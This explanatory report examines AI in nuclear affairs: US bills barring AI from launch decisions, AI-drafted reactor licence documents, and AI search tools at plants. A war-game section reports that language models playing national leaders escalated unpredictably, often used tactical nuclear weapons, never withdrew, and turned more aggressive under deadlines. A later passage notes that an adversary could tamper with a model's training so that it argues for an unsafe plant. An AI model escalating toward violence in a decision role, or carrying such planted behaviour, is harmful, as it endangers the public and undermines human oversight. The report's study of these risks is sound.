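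The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the model was unfit, the military should not use it for such questions until it has been right often enough on old manifests whose cargoes are known. If the checks were at fault, someone other than the author should compare any claim that could cause forces to be deployed with the original document, whether a person or a chatbot made the claim. The second remedy is more urgent because even a model that passed the test would occasionally be wrong, and a reader who checked the manifest could have stopped this report however poor the chatbot was.

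## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The officials who called off the boarding had time to recheck the manifest, but a president who learns that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide whether to launch, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Hardly anyone argues that a machine should make this decision, and in 2026 American lawmakers proposed several bans on letting AI make it. Most of these bans would still let AI supply the warning and advice the president acts on.

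### From a sensor to a launch order

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to direct its nuclear weapons. In the United States, early-warning satellites first detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars then pick up the missile in flight. Officers assess whether the signals amount to an attack and where it comes from. The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, hears the assessment and a set of prepared options, then decides how to respond. If the president orders a launch, the military transmits the order in code, and crews check the code before they launch.

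The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems, although people often picture a single decision. If a country plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land, the whole process may have to fit into a few minutes. In other crises, leaders may have days or weeks.

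A ban on AI "launching" weapons covers a program that sends the order or fires the missile by itself, but not one that reports an attack, estimates its size or drafts the president's options. Yet the best-known close call began with a false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. If Petrov had believed the warning and his superiors had fired back, the launch would not have violated such a ban, because humans would have made every decision.

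Governments have good reasons to want AI in the earlier stages. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that AI speeds up decisions and improves warning and targeting, but also brings new vulnerabilities and uncertainty. A language model could, for example, condense radar tracks, satellite data and intelligence reports into one paragraph for a commander. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would still allow this advisory use.

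### What the texts forbid

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, the United States enacted Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. In 2026, Democratic senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand went further, Slotkin with the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* and Gillibrand with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee then included a ban in its draft of the 2027 defence act, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

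| Text | Act barred | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | None by name; humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None stated | Political statement, not binding |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | None outright; AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decision | None stated | In force as a statement of policy |
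| Slotkin's bill, March 2026 | Using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" | None for nuclear weapons | Introduced and referred to committee |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | The same, and using AI to select nuclear targets | Cyber defence; protecting forces from specific threats | Introduced and referred to committee |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence act, June 2026 | Using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | None reported | Approved in committee; Congress had passed no final act by mid-November 2026 |

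Section 1638 is the only one of the five that is law. It is a mild provision that sets no penalty and supports using AI to strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, also interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation.

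The newer texts differ in wording, and each may leave a gap its sponsors did not intend. Slotkin's bill bars AI from the "execution" of a launch. Read literally, it would allow a program to make the decision to launch as long as a crew turned the keys. The committee's draft would prevent this because it bars AI from the "decision", but it might allow software to pass a president's order to the missiles with no person in between. A law that barred AI from both the decision and the execution would close both gaps.

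Gillibrand's bill is the broadest because it also bars AI from choosing nuclear targets. The earlier *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2023 dealt with target selection too, but only by weapons without "meaningful human control". An officer's approval of an AI-chosen target might have satisfied that rule, but it would not satisfy Gillibrand's bill. Her ban could also cover some planning software already in use, not just chatbots, because it takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law that covers machines making predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

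The bill isn't entirely consistent. One section forbids AI in nuclear targeting and launch, but another lists the same uses among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official may approve after realistic testing and a legal review. The definition of "high-consequence" also mentions any use relating to nuclear command and control, but the list of uses that the Pentagon must put in this category omits early warning. Whether a warning program would need the tests may therefore depend on the defence secretary.

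The government's own policy is broader than any of the bills in one respect. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by ExecutiveGov, promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and "informing" includes warning and assessment. The Trump administration repeated the promise in slightly different words in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But an administration can change its policy without Congress, and an officer reading a program's conclusion aloud to the president would arguably satisfy the current one.

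### How far the bans have got

The latest defence act in force is the 2026 act. The Institute for Law & AI lists five of its AI provisions as particularly important, and none of the five is specifically about nuclear weapons. A binding ban therefore depends on the 2027 act or a separate law.

Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced her bill, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence act, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The committee's draft mostly follows a different bill, by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang notes that it bans AI from launch decisions but not from nuclear targeting.

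The draft then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the start of debate on 14 July, and that their leader cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version eight days later by 219 votes to 206. The House committee's text had left much more to the Pentagon's discretion. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the idea would probably return if this year's act left it out.

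### Language models as wartime leaders

Some of the public alarm about AI and nuclear weapons comes from war games in which language models play heads of government. In an influential early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, a single model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150.

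All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had received no training beyond pretraining. Its stated reason for a nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, and nobody would offer that version of GPT-4 to a military commander.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in a study published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but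 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The 95% figure comes from only 21 games in one simulation, and Payne's rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent action to imitate accidents. The figure also lacks a human baseline. People sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too, knowing that nobody will die. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and shifted a lot when the researchers changed the scenario. Those models were older than Payne's, and the crisis was not nuclear.

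A simulated leader also does a different job from an advisory tool in a command post. In the games, the model's choice takes effect at once, so the model is used for control rather than advice. It gets a short written scenario and a menu that includes nuclear strikes, and it may well treat the scenario as fiction. A tool in a command post would more likely summarise sensor data or compare options for officers who have other sources and are accountable for the result. None of the three experiments measured how often such a tool's summaries are wrong or how often officers act on the mistakes, which researchers would need to know to judge it.

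The results bear on the idea of handing the launch decision itself to an AI model. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is the most worrying result, because a real nuclear crisis would have one. Someone who had tested that model only in open-ended games would have concluded it was cautious.

### Human control and the engineering standard

Requiring human control makes a specific person responsible for a launch. An engineer would also ask how often the warning that person receives is allowed to be wrong, and none of the five texts gives a figure.

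The highest tolerable error rate can be calculated as it was for the hospital boiler, again with invented numbers. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 events a year, such as rocket tests and satellite launches, and mistakes a harmless one for an attack with probability *p*. Officers believe one false alarm in ten and pass it on, and the president would launch in response to one in 100 of those. The chance of a mistaken nuclear launch in any year is then about 1,000 × *p* × 1/10 × 1/100, which equals *p*. If society would tolerate one mistaken launch in a million years, *p* must be no higher than one in a million.

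Engineers would need about three million representative events without a false alarm to show this by testing with 95% confidence. At 1,000 events a year, the real sensors would take 3,000 years to supply them, so engineers would have to simulate nearly all of them. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to check the simulator against. Engineers would need a separate limit for missed attacks, because a program that never raises the alarm would pass the false-alarm test.

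Human control enters this calculation only as the one in ten and the one in 100. A law that requires those people to be there can't make them sceptical. If the officers came to trust the program and passed on half of its false alarms, the risk would be five times higher without anyone breaking the law. The false report about the Chinese ship got past people in much the same way. Parke (2023), a campaigner against nuclear weapons, made this objection early, and added that even AI used only in the sensors would shorten the time leaders have to decide.

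The opposite could also happen, since a program that recognised a launch sooner would give the president more time. The result depends on whether the officers use the extra minutes to check the warning.

AI could also introduce a common-cause failure. American officers look for confirmation from both satellites and radar. If one model interpreted the data from both, a single mistake could produce two matching false alarms.

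The same senators do ask for evidence that autonomous weapons are reliable. Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive its limits on these weapons only if tests show that the weapon errs no more often than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has no nuclear clause, but it would require certain autonomous weapons to meet the Pentagon's reliability standards, and to pass again after any major software update. If both bills became law, a drone that picks its own targets would face a stricter test than a program used to warn the president of incoming missiles.

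### Why defenders prefer a fixed line

Supporters of a ban can reply that it was never meant to depend on AI's reliability. In its summary *AI Guardrails Act*, Slotkin's office (2026) argues that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits" of AI. On this view, a conditional bar would be worse than a permanent one, because it would let a machine launch nuclear weapons once it had scored well enough. And if the required score is one error in a million, a certificate that a program had reached it would deserve little trust, because there are no real attacks to test against.

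Compliance with a fixed rule is also easier to check than a model's accuracy, and the result stays valid when a supplier updates the model. But an inspector would still struggle to tell whether the human who gives the order relies too heavily on what a screen shows.

Rival countries lack even a simple way to check each other's promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China and the United States can't inspect the software in each other's command posts, and the agreement between Biden and Xi included no inspections. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it regards human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint, according to the Arms Control Association, but that is also only a declaration. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found few government efforts that deal specifically with AI in nuclear forces. Public promises still have some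 value, since a government that has made one would find it awkward to announce an automatic launch system.

The political argument for an outright ban is strong. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the ban on AI launch decisions into its base text while the administration was pressing for faster adoption of AI nearly everywhere else. Slotkin had predicted this for her own proposals. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* (2026). Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting, which would have interfered with more of the Pentagon's plans, did not get in. A numerical limit on errors in nuclear warning would probably have fared worse, because the military would have had to tell its overseers how often the present system is wrong.

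The ban has won agreement easily partly because it would require little change, since the Pentagon already says it won't let AI decide on a launch. González, an expert quoted by Responsible Statecraft, says it is misleading to suggest that the bills would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. A law would still be worth having because it would also bind later administrations.

Congress could keep the fixed ban on AI in launch decisions and apply Slotkin's clause to the earlier stages. A warning program would have to do at least as well as trained officers on the same simulated events, counting both false alarms and missed attacks. Passing this test would fall far short of proving an error rate of one in a million. But the military could run the comparison in exercises it already holds, and the officers who use the program would learn which events it tends to get wrong.

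## Generative AI in nuclear licensing

Reactor companies, national laboratories and the regulator already use language models. Engineers who apply for a reactor licence use them mostly for drafting, and they have months to check what they submit. The AI Now Institute still wants the US government to ban even that use.

### What a licence application proves

A company that wants to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will adequately protect the public. Its main evidence is a safety analysis report. The report describes the site and the plant, sets out what could go wrong, how likely that is and what would follow, and explains how the company will control the risk. The British equivalent is a safety case. According to *Fission for Algorithms*, which Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf wrote for the AI Now Institute,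 licensing continues for the whole life of a plant, from the choice of site to dismantling.

The regulator uses the application to find weaknesses. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, by Nakanishi, a branch chief at the NRC, describes how the agency reviews a company's request to raise the output of an existing plant. Staff first check whether the application is complete enough to accept. Specialists from 17 branches then examine about 120 technical areas. They draft their evaluation, leaving gaps where they lack information, then question the company and use its answers to fill the gaps.

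Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, name three demands that make these reports hard to write. Reviewers must be able to trace every factual claim to a source document. A figure such as the reactor's power must be the same in every chapter, though different people may write the chapters years apart. And the report must cover every topic that the NRC's guidance lists. Failing to meet any of these demands can lead to more questions and delay the licence.

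### The drafting tools

Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced in July 2025 that they would use AI to assemble safety reports. The tool splits the applicant's documents into chunks. For each section of the report, it retrieves the chunks that best match the instructions and passes them to a language model, which writes the text. People verify the drafts, and the tool performs no analyses, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2025).

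The settings for this retrieval affect the content of the report. When INL's researchers used chunks of 300 tokens, the draft described the reactor building at length and neglected the other structures. With chunks of 2,400 tokens, the draft was repetitive. When they let the tool retrieve loosely related chunks, the draft included features that many nuclear plants have but that the source documents did not clearly support.

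Several companies offer similar products. The start-up Everstar sells a tool called Gordian. Westinghouse has trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear data to support licensing, and Atomic Canyon is working with INL and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to the AI Now Institute. The operator Southern Nuclear uses AI agents in its engineering and licensing work (Microsoft, *AI for nuclear energy*). Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said in October 2026 that it uses AI for its NRC paperwork and to check its plans and designs (Cowboy State Daily, *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026). Checking designs goes beyond drafting documents, and engineers may examine a design less carefully once the AI has passed it.

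The NRC's own tool, SimplifAI, answers questions from a curated set of documents. Staff use it to summarise applications and check them for required elements, and are testing whether it can compare them with earlier ones. In one of Nakanishi's examples, it sorts the technical sections of an application into three bins under the NRC's graded approach to reviews. He groups this with routine administrative work, but if the bins determine how closely specialists look, they could miss a serious problem in a section put in the wrong bin. Nakanishi says a human must always stay in the loop.

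### One wrong number, from the draft to the plant

In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory had Microsoft's tool draft one chapter of a safety report. The chapter covered DOME, a containment building for testing small reactors at the laboratory, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. The design document limits leakage from the building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 pounds per square inch. The draft gave 10,500, a figure no source document supported.

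INL's staff caught this error, and nobody built anything on it. But suppose the same sentence appeared in a draft for a commercial reactor.

Software might catch the wrong figure first. The INL system that Mandelli and colleagues describe compares each sentence with the source documents and flags those with too little similarity in meaning, so a sentence that matches its source except for one number would probably pass. The system also searches the finished report for figures that differ between chapters. It would flag the 10,500 if 5,500 appeared in another chapter, but not if the wrong figure appeared only once or in every chapter. Microsoft's tool has a feature for validating a whole document, but that feature was not working during INL's test.

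The company's engineers read the draft next. INL's reviewers noticed that the chapter gave the reactor a thermal power of 600 megawatts, when DOME can hold at most 20. An expert sees that error at once, but 10,500 looks about as plausible as 5,500, so the engineer has to check the figure in the design document. Each check may take a minute, and a full report contains many numbers.

The application then goes to the NRC, which would first check that the report states a leakage limit, but not whether the limit is right. Later, a specialist might compare the limit with the leakage assumed in the accident analysis, which engineers use to calculate the radiation dose to people nearby. If that analysis assumes 5,500, the specialist would ask the company to explain the difference, and the mistake would cause only a delay.

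If nobody makes the comparison, the procedure for testing the finished building may contain the wrong limit. A building that leaks 9,000 cubic centimetres per second would then pass the test, although it leaks 64% more than the accident analysis assumes. This hazard would harm nobody unless an accident released radioactive gas inside the building, in which case more gas would escape than the company had told the regulator to expect.

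A tired engineer could also mistype the number, and the same checks would apply. Those checks protect the public less if each reader assumes that someone earlier has compared the number with its source.

### Accuracy on licensing documents

The leakage error came from an old model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Microsoft's tool ran on it because no newer model had been approved for the government's secure cloud. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same task to two newer chatbots, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both reported the limit correctly. Both scored 5 on a five-point scale for factual correctness, while Microsoft's tool scored 2.

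GPT-5.2's draft also left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement leaves its safe range. A reviewer can't find an omission like this by checking the numbers on the page. Claude's draft described the system in detail and scored 5 on every measure, but the comparison covered only one section of one chapter.

Mandelli and colleagues tried their system on the safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The model wrote 47 of the 53 sections, and the researchers counted four critical factual errors. In one, the model described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, when it is low-enriched. The software had retrieved NRC guidance for other types of reactor, so the model repeated a detail that was true of one of those. The draft also contained 201 markers where the model had found no information on a required topic. These are useful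 because a human author might have written the section without mentioning the gap. The researchers corrected the failures by changing the instructions, and reported that no unsupported claims remained in the nine sections they redrafted.

A US Department of Energy spokesperson told Nuclear News that Everstar's tool had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges in a trial for the department (*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). In the hospital boiler, this would be like confusing the normal pressure of 10 bar with the 15 bar at which the drum may burst. When the Department of Energy (2026) announced the trial, it praised the document's "quality, rigor, and depth" and did not mention the problem.

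None of these tests was independent. INL's comparison comes closest, since the laboratory did not make the product and published the product's errors. But INL is Microsoft's partner and plans to use such tools. Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an objective standard for judging AI-written nuclear documents. The Department of Energy says the Everstar project is developing a scoring scheme, but a test from outside these projects would be more convincing.

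### The pressure for speed

In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its rules and speed up its decisions. According to *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), the order limits a review to a year and a half. For comparison, Dave cites seven years and $500 million for NuScale, which designs small reactors.

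The NRC has since proposed 553 pages of changes, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, wants to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The commission has also made it easier for companies to reuse test data and analyses from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists feared this could let companies avoid independent review. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate every application itself. Everstar's trial fits this policy because the tool turned a safety document written for the Department of Energy into part of an NRC application. A mistake in the original document could easily carry over into the application.

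The NRC is losing the people who would find such mistakes. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said the agency had lost its most experienced people. Nieh promised at the same hearing that there would be no "rubber-stamping".

Supporters of faster licensing point out that delay also does harm. Microsoft argues that permitting can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars before construction starts, while demand for carbon-free electricity keeps rising. Delaying a reactor could keep a coal or gas plant running longer and polluting more. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells the software and has agreed to buy nuclear power. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that the public would benefit if a reactor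 served only a data centre. Their objection is weaker for a reactor that supplies the grid.

It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from writing. Dave's group analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found no blocking issue in 95% of the exchanges between companies and the NRC. This suggests routine questions and answers take up much of the time. If so, software that finds answers in the applicant's files could help without writing any of the safety analysis.

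### Who measured the savings

Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a white paper that sets out plans for testing Microsoft's tool, said the approach could cut drafting and review times by as much as 50%. This figure was a projection, but the Department of Energy later repeated it, in almost the same words, as something that "a recent study" had highlighted.

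| Claimed saving | Who gives the figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 208 pages in one day instead of four to six weeks | Department of Energy | One trial, compared with a typical time for a human team; expert review came afterwards |
| About half the work of writing a safety analysis | Sinha Roy and colleagues | Reviewers' estimate after reading one chapter |
| 92% off the permitting process at the reactor company Aalo Atomics, worth $80 million a year | Microsoft | No method given |
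| 15 months and $28 million instead of seven years and $500 million | Dave | A projection for a proposed system |

Nobody has timed two teams writing the same document to the same standard, one with AI and one without. The INL estimate is the most informative because it comes from people who write such reports, but they judged how much work the draft would save without finishing the report. They also found the draft wordy, repetitive and short of numbers. Dave's slides are inconsistent, since they end with a time saving of 65%, but going from seven years to 15 months would save 82%.

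Drafting time is also only part of the total. If a chapter takes one day to write instead of six weeks, but engineers then need five weeks to check it, the company saves less than a week.

### The argument for a ban

Guerra and Khlaaf first object that treating licensing as paperwork misses its purpose, which is to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. An engineer who has to explain why a cooling system is adequate may discover that it isn't. If a model writes the explanation, the engineer may never work through the reasoning.

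This argument would hold even if the models were perfectly accurate. It is strong for hazard analysis and safety reasoning but weak for site descriptions and lists of abbreviations. INL's test partly supports the concern, because the team that produced the draft was not made up of nuclear safety specialists. Sinha Roy and colleagues present this as an advantage.

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that models make subtle mistakes, that reviewers tend to trust fluent text, and that checking the text properly would take longer than writing it. They cite an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. The programmers believed the tools had made them faster, which is a reason to be careful with the INL reviewers' estimate. Newer tools might give a different result, and writing code is different from writing a safety report.

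Their last objection is that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it produced a convincing case for an unsafe plant, or extract design data that would help a country build nuclear weapons. INL ran Microsoft's tool in a secure government cloud, which reduces the risk of leaks but does not rule out tampering during the model's training.

The AI Now Institute has turned the argument into a one-paragraph proposal for the federal government to ban generative AI systems from the nuclear-energy permitting process, "where safety is at stake". Narrow machine learning would remain legal. The proposal does not distinguish applicants from the regulator, so it would apparently ban SimplifAI too. It also includes no test that would end the ban.

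The phrase about safety may describe the whole process, in which case the ban covers every document, or it may limit the ban to documents that affect safety. The difference matters for projects like one at the University of Wyoming, where researchers plan to have a language model pass data between established programs that simulate heat in nuclear fuel, partly to streamline licensing, according to Cowboy State Daily. The model will not write safety arguments, but the simulation results may be used to support them.

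### Whether the evidence still holds

The proposal rests on research from 2024 and 2025, some of which is outdated. One source is a test in which GPT-4o and Claude models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. The models answered from memory, whereas a licensing tool gives the model the relevant documents. The institute also cites reports that newer models hallucinate more, but in INL's comparison the newer models made fewer factual errors. The institute claims that OpenAI has conceded that hallucinations cannot be eliminated, but this contradicts the company's own position.

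In March 2025, NASA researchers reviewed proposals for using language models to write or assess safety arguments. They found no study of how such automation affects the people who supervise it, and warned that the automation might "set the human up to fail". The trials at INL do not fill this gap, because nobody measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

Industry and government rely on those reviewers. The Department of Energy describes the approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Jackson Harter, a scientist at INL, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets him "between 70 and 90%" of the way and that the expert remains responsible. Experts who are held responsible have a reason to check, but they may still find a wrong leakage limit just as hard to spot.

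INL could measure how well analysts catch errors by planting some in both AI-written and human-written drafts. If the analysts found nearly all of them in both, a ban on AI drafting would be hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. If they missed many more in the AI's drafts, expert review would be a much weaker safeguard than promised.

The NRC would need its own trial, since its inventory of AI projects lists tests of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini. If a company drafts an application with one of these models and the NRC screens it with the same one, both may overlook the same omission. The NRC could avoid this common-cause failure by having staff decide, without the model's help, which sections need the closest review.

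## AI in the operation of nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have used language models mostly for paperwork, such as the operating procedures, inspection records and reports to the regulator that staff write and read over a reactor's decades of operation. No foundation model is known to have performed a safety function at a nuclear power plant. How close a model comes to doing so depends on which equipment its output can affect, and nuclear engineers already rank equipment by its importance to safety.

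### How engineers rank a plant's functions

The reactor protection system ranks highest in importance to safety. It measures quantities such as the reactor's power and the pressure of the cooling water. If enough readings pass a fixed limit, it drops the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, so other safety systems start pumps to cool it. These systems act without waiting for human approval because a person would be too slow.

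Nuclear plants have long relied on machines that act without a human. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian (CNSC), British (ONR) and American (NRC) nuclear regulators call this automation, because the equipment follows rules that engineers set in advance. They use "autonomy" for a system that responds to situations nobody programmed it for. A protection system is acceptable because its rules are simple enough to check, but a language model has no such rules.

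The international standard IEC 61226 sorts a nuclear plant's functions into three categories by their role in safety and leaves the rest unclassified. Countries treat borderline functions differently, and American rules mainly distinguish "safety-related" equipment from everything else.

| Category | Typical functions | Software standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shutting down the reactor, starting emergency cooling | IEC 60880 |
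| B | Bringing the plant to a lasting safe state after the first emergency actions | IEC 62138 |
| C | Detecting fires, monitoring radiation | IEC 62138, with lighter requirements |
| Unclassified | Searching documents, scheduling work | No nuclear safety standard |

IEC 61513 covers whole systems and is the nuclear version of IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels. A system that performs several functions has to meet the requirements for the most important one. Engineers also have to separate systems of different importance so that a fault in a less important system can't disable a more important one. For example, a protection system may send readings to an office computer but must not accept commands from it.

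For category A software, IEC 60880 requires engineers to trace each requirement through the design to the code and to show that the program's behavior and response time are always predictable. People who did not write the program must verify it. IEC 62138 requires less evidence for categories B and C and makes it easier to use commercial software. A language model would fail the category A requirements on traceability alone. In category C, engineers could at least try to justify using one with test results and strict limits on what its output can affect.

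### Search tools at Diablo Canyon and elsewhere

In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, would install a document-search tool called Neutron Enterprise. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear* (2025) reports that the start-up Atomic Canyon built it by downloading about 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and training models on the Frontier supercomputer to recognise nuclear vocabulary. The models turn each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "reactor trip" can therefore find a report that only uses the word "scram".

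The tool runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, without a cloud connection, so that internal documents stay on site. The first users could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports later in 2025, along with generated summaries, which may be wrong but do not change the source documents.

A search tool like this is unclassified under IEC 61226. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". Executives at the two companies told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in operations. The state committee that inspects Diablo Canyon first learned of the project from the press. After two visits, it called the plant's use of AI positive and had no safety concerns. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society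 said a narrow search tool could be useful but doubted that its use would stop there.

In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) opened a similar product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to commercial plants across North America. One part of NIVA answers questions from industry documents, and another searches reports of past incidents. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), NIVA also draws on private operating records and procedures for correcting equipment problems. A third part, still in development, will guide users through troubleshooting. This partly supports Kneese's prediction, since troubleshooting advice involves the equipment more directly than document search does.

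Staff at nearly all of the 94 working American reactors can now use AI, and those at most of them have begun to, according to iXBT's *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. They use it to search archives, draft reports for regulators and find out how others solved a similar problem. The Russian headline, which translates as "Operating US nuclear reactors have been connected to AI", suggests much more than the article describes.

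The AI used closest to the reactor core seems to be narrow. The American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* reports a 2025 prize for software that forecasts the thermal limits engineers use to keep fuel from overheating in boiling-water reactors. Its makers developed it with Constellation and Southern Nuclear, two large operators. A bar on foundation models would probably not affect the software.

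### The operators' case

The strongest argument for better search comes from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a minor cooling fault led to a partial meltdown. Investigators blamed flawed instruments and alarms and poor emergency training, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. A valve had stuck open, and operators had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. Both things had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, with the same type of valve. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

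The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and one of its jobs is to circulate reports of such incidents. NIVA searches INPO's collection by meaning, so an engineer could describe an odd combination of pressure and water level and find a similar event reported in different words. This might well prevent an accident one day, but it would not have helped at Three Mile Island, because the warning was in an internal memo at the manufacturer that no search by the plant's staff would have found.

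Operators also want to save time and preserve knowledge as experienced staff leave. PG&E estimates that Diablo Canyon's staff spend 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, roughly the work of seven or eight full-time employees. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of the AI company Nuclearn, says the company's software reduces mental load and shows which revision of a document each citation comes from. Knowing the revision is useful because an outdated procedure can look just like the current one.

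But saved hours don't prove that people make fewer mistakes. Plants already record procedural errors, so an operator could give the assistant to some maintenance crews before others and compare the two groups' error rates. If the crews with the assistant made fewer mistakes, the case for these tools would be much stronger.

### How an office tool can affect the plant

Lauderdale says AI search isn't risky because a worker who doesn't find a document can go back to the old way of searching. But workers will only do that if they know something is missing. If ten incident reports describe a fault in a pump and the assistant finds nine, the list looks complete, and the tenth may contain an important detail that the others lack. A plant could measure how often the assistant misses documents by asking it old questions for which engineers already know all the relevant documents.

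One wrong maintenance instruction can disable a safety system and its backup together. Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100 (these figures are invented). If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. Suppose also that in one round of maintenance in 1,000, an AI assistant's summary lists the wrong grease for the bearings, and that technicians catch nine out of ten such errors. In one round in 10,000, both pumps get a grease that ruins them, which roughly doubles the chance that neither will work. Plants can service the pumps at different times with different crews, but this helps less if both crews ask the same assistant.

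CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe how an AI system used only on the turbine could affect reactor safety. The turbine generates electricity and is not part of the reactor's protection, so a review of the turbine alone would not reveal the problem. In their example, the AI system studies the turbine's maintenance records and recommends doing some of the work less often. The turbine then trips more often, and some of these trips also shut down the reactor, which puts extra demands on the protection system.

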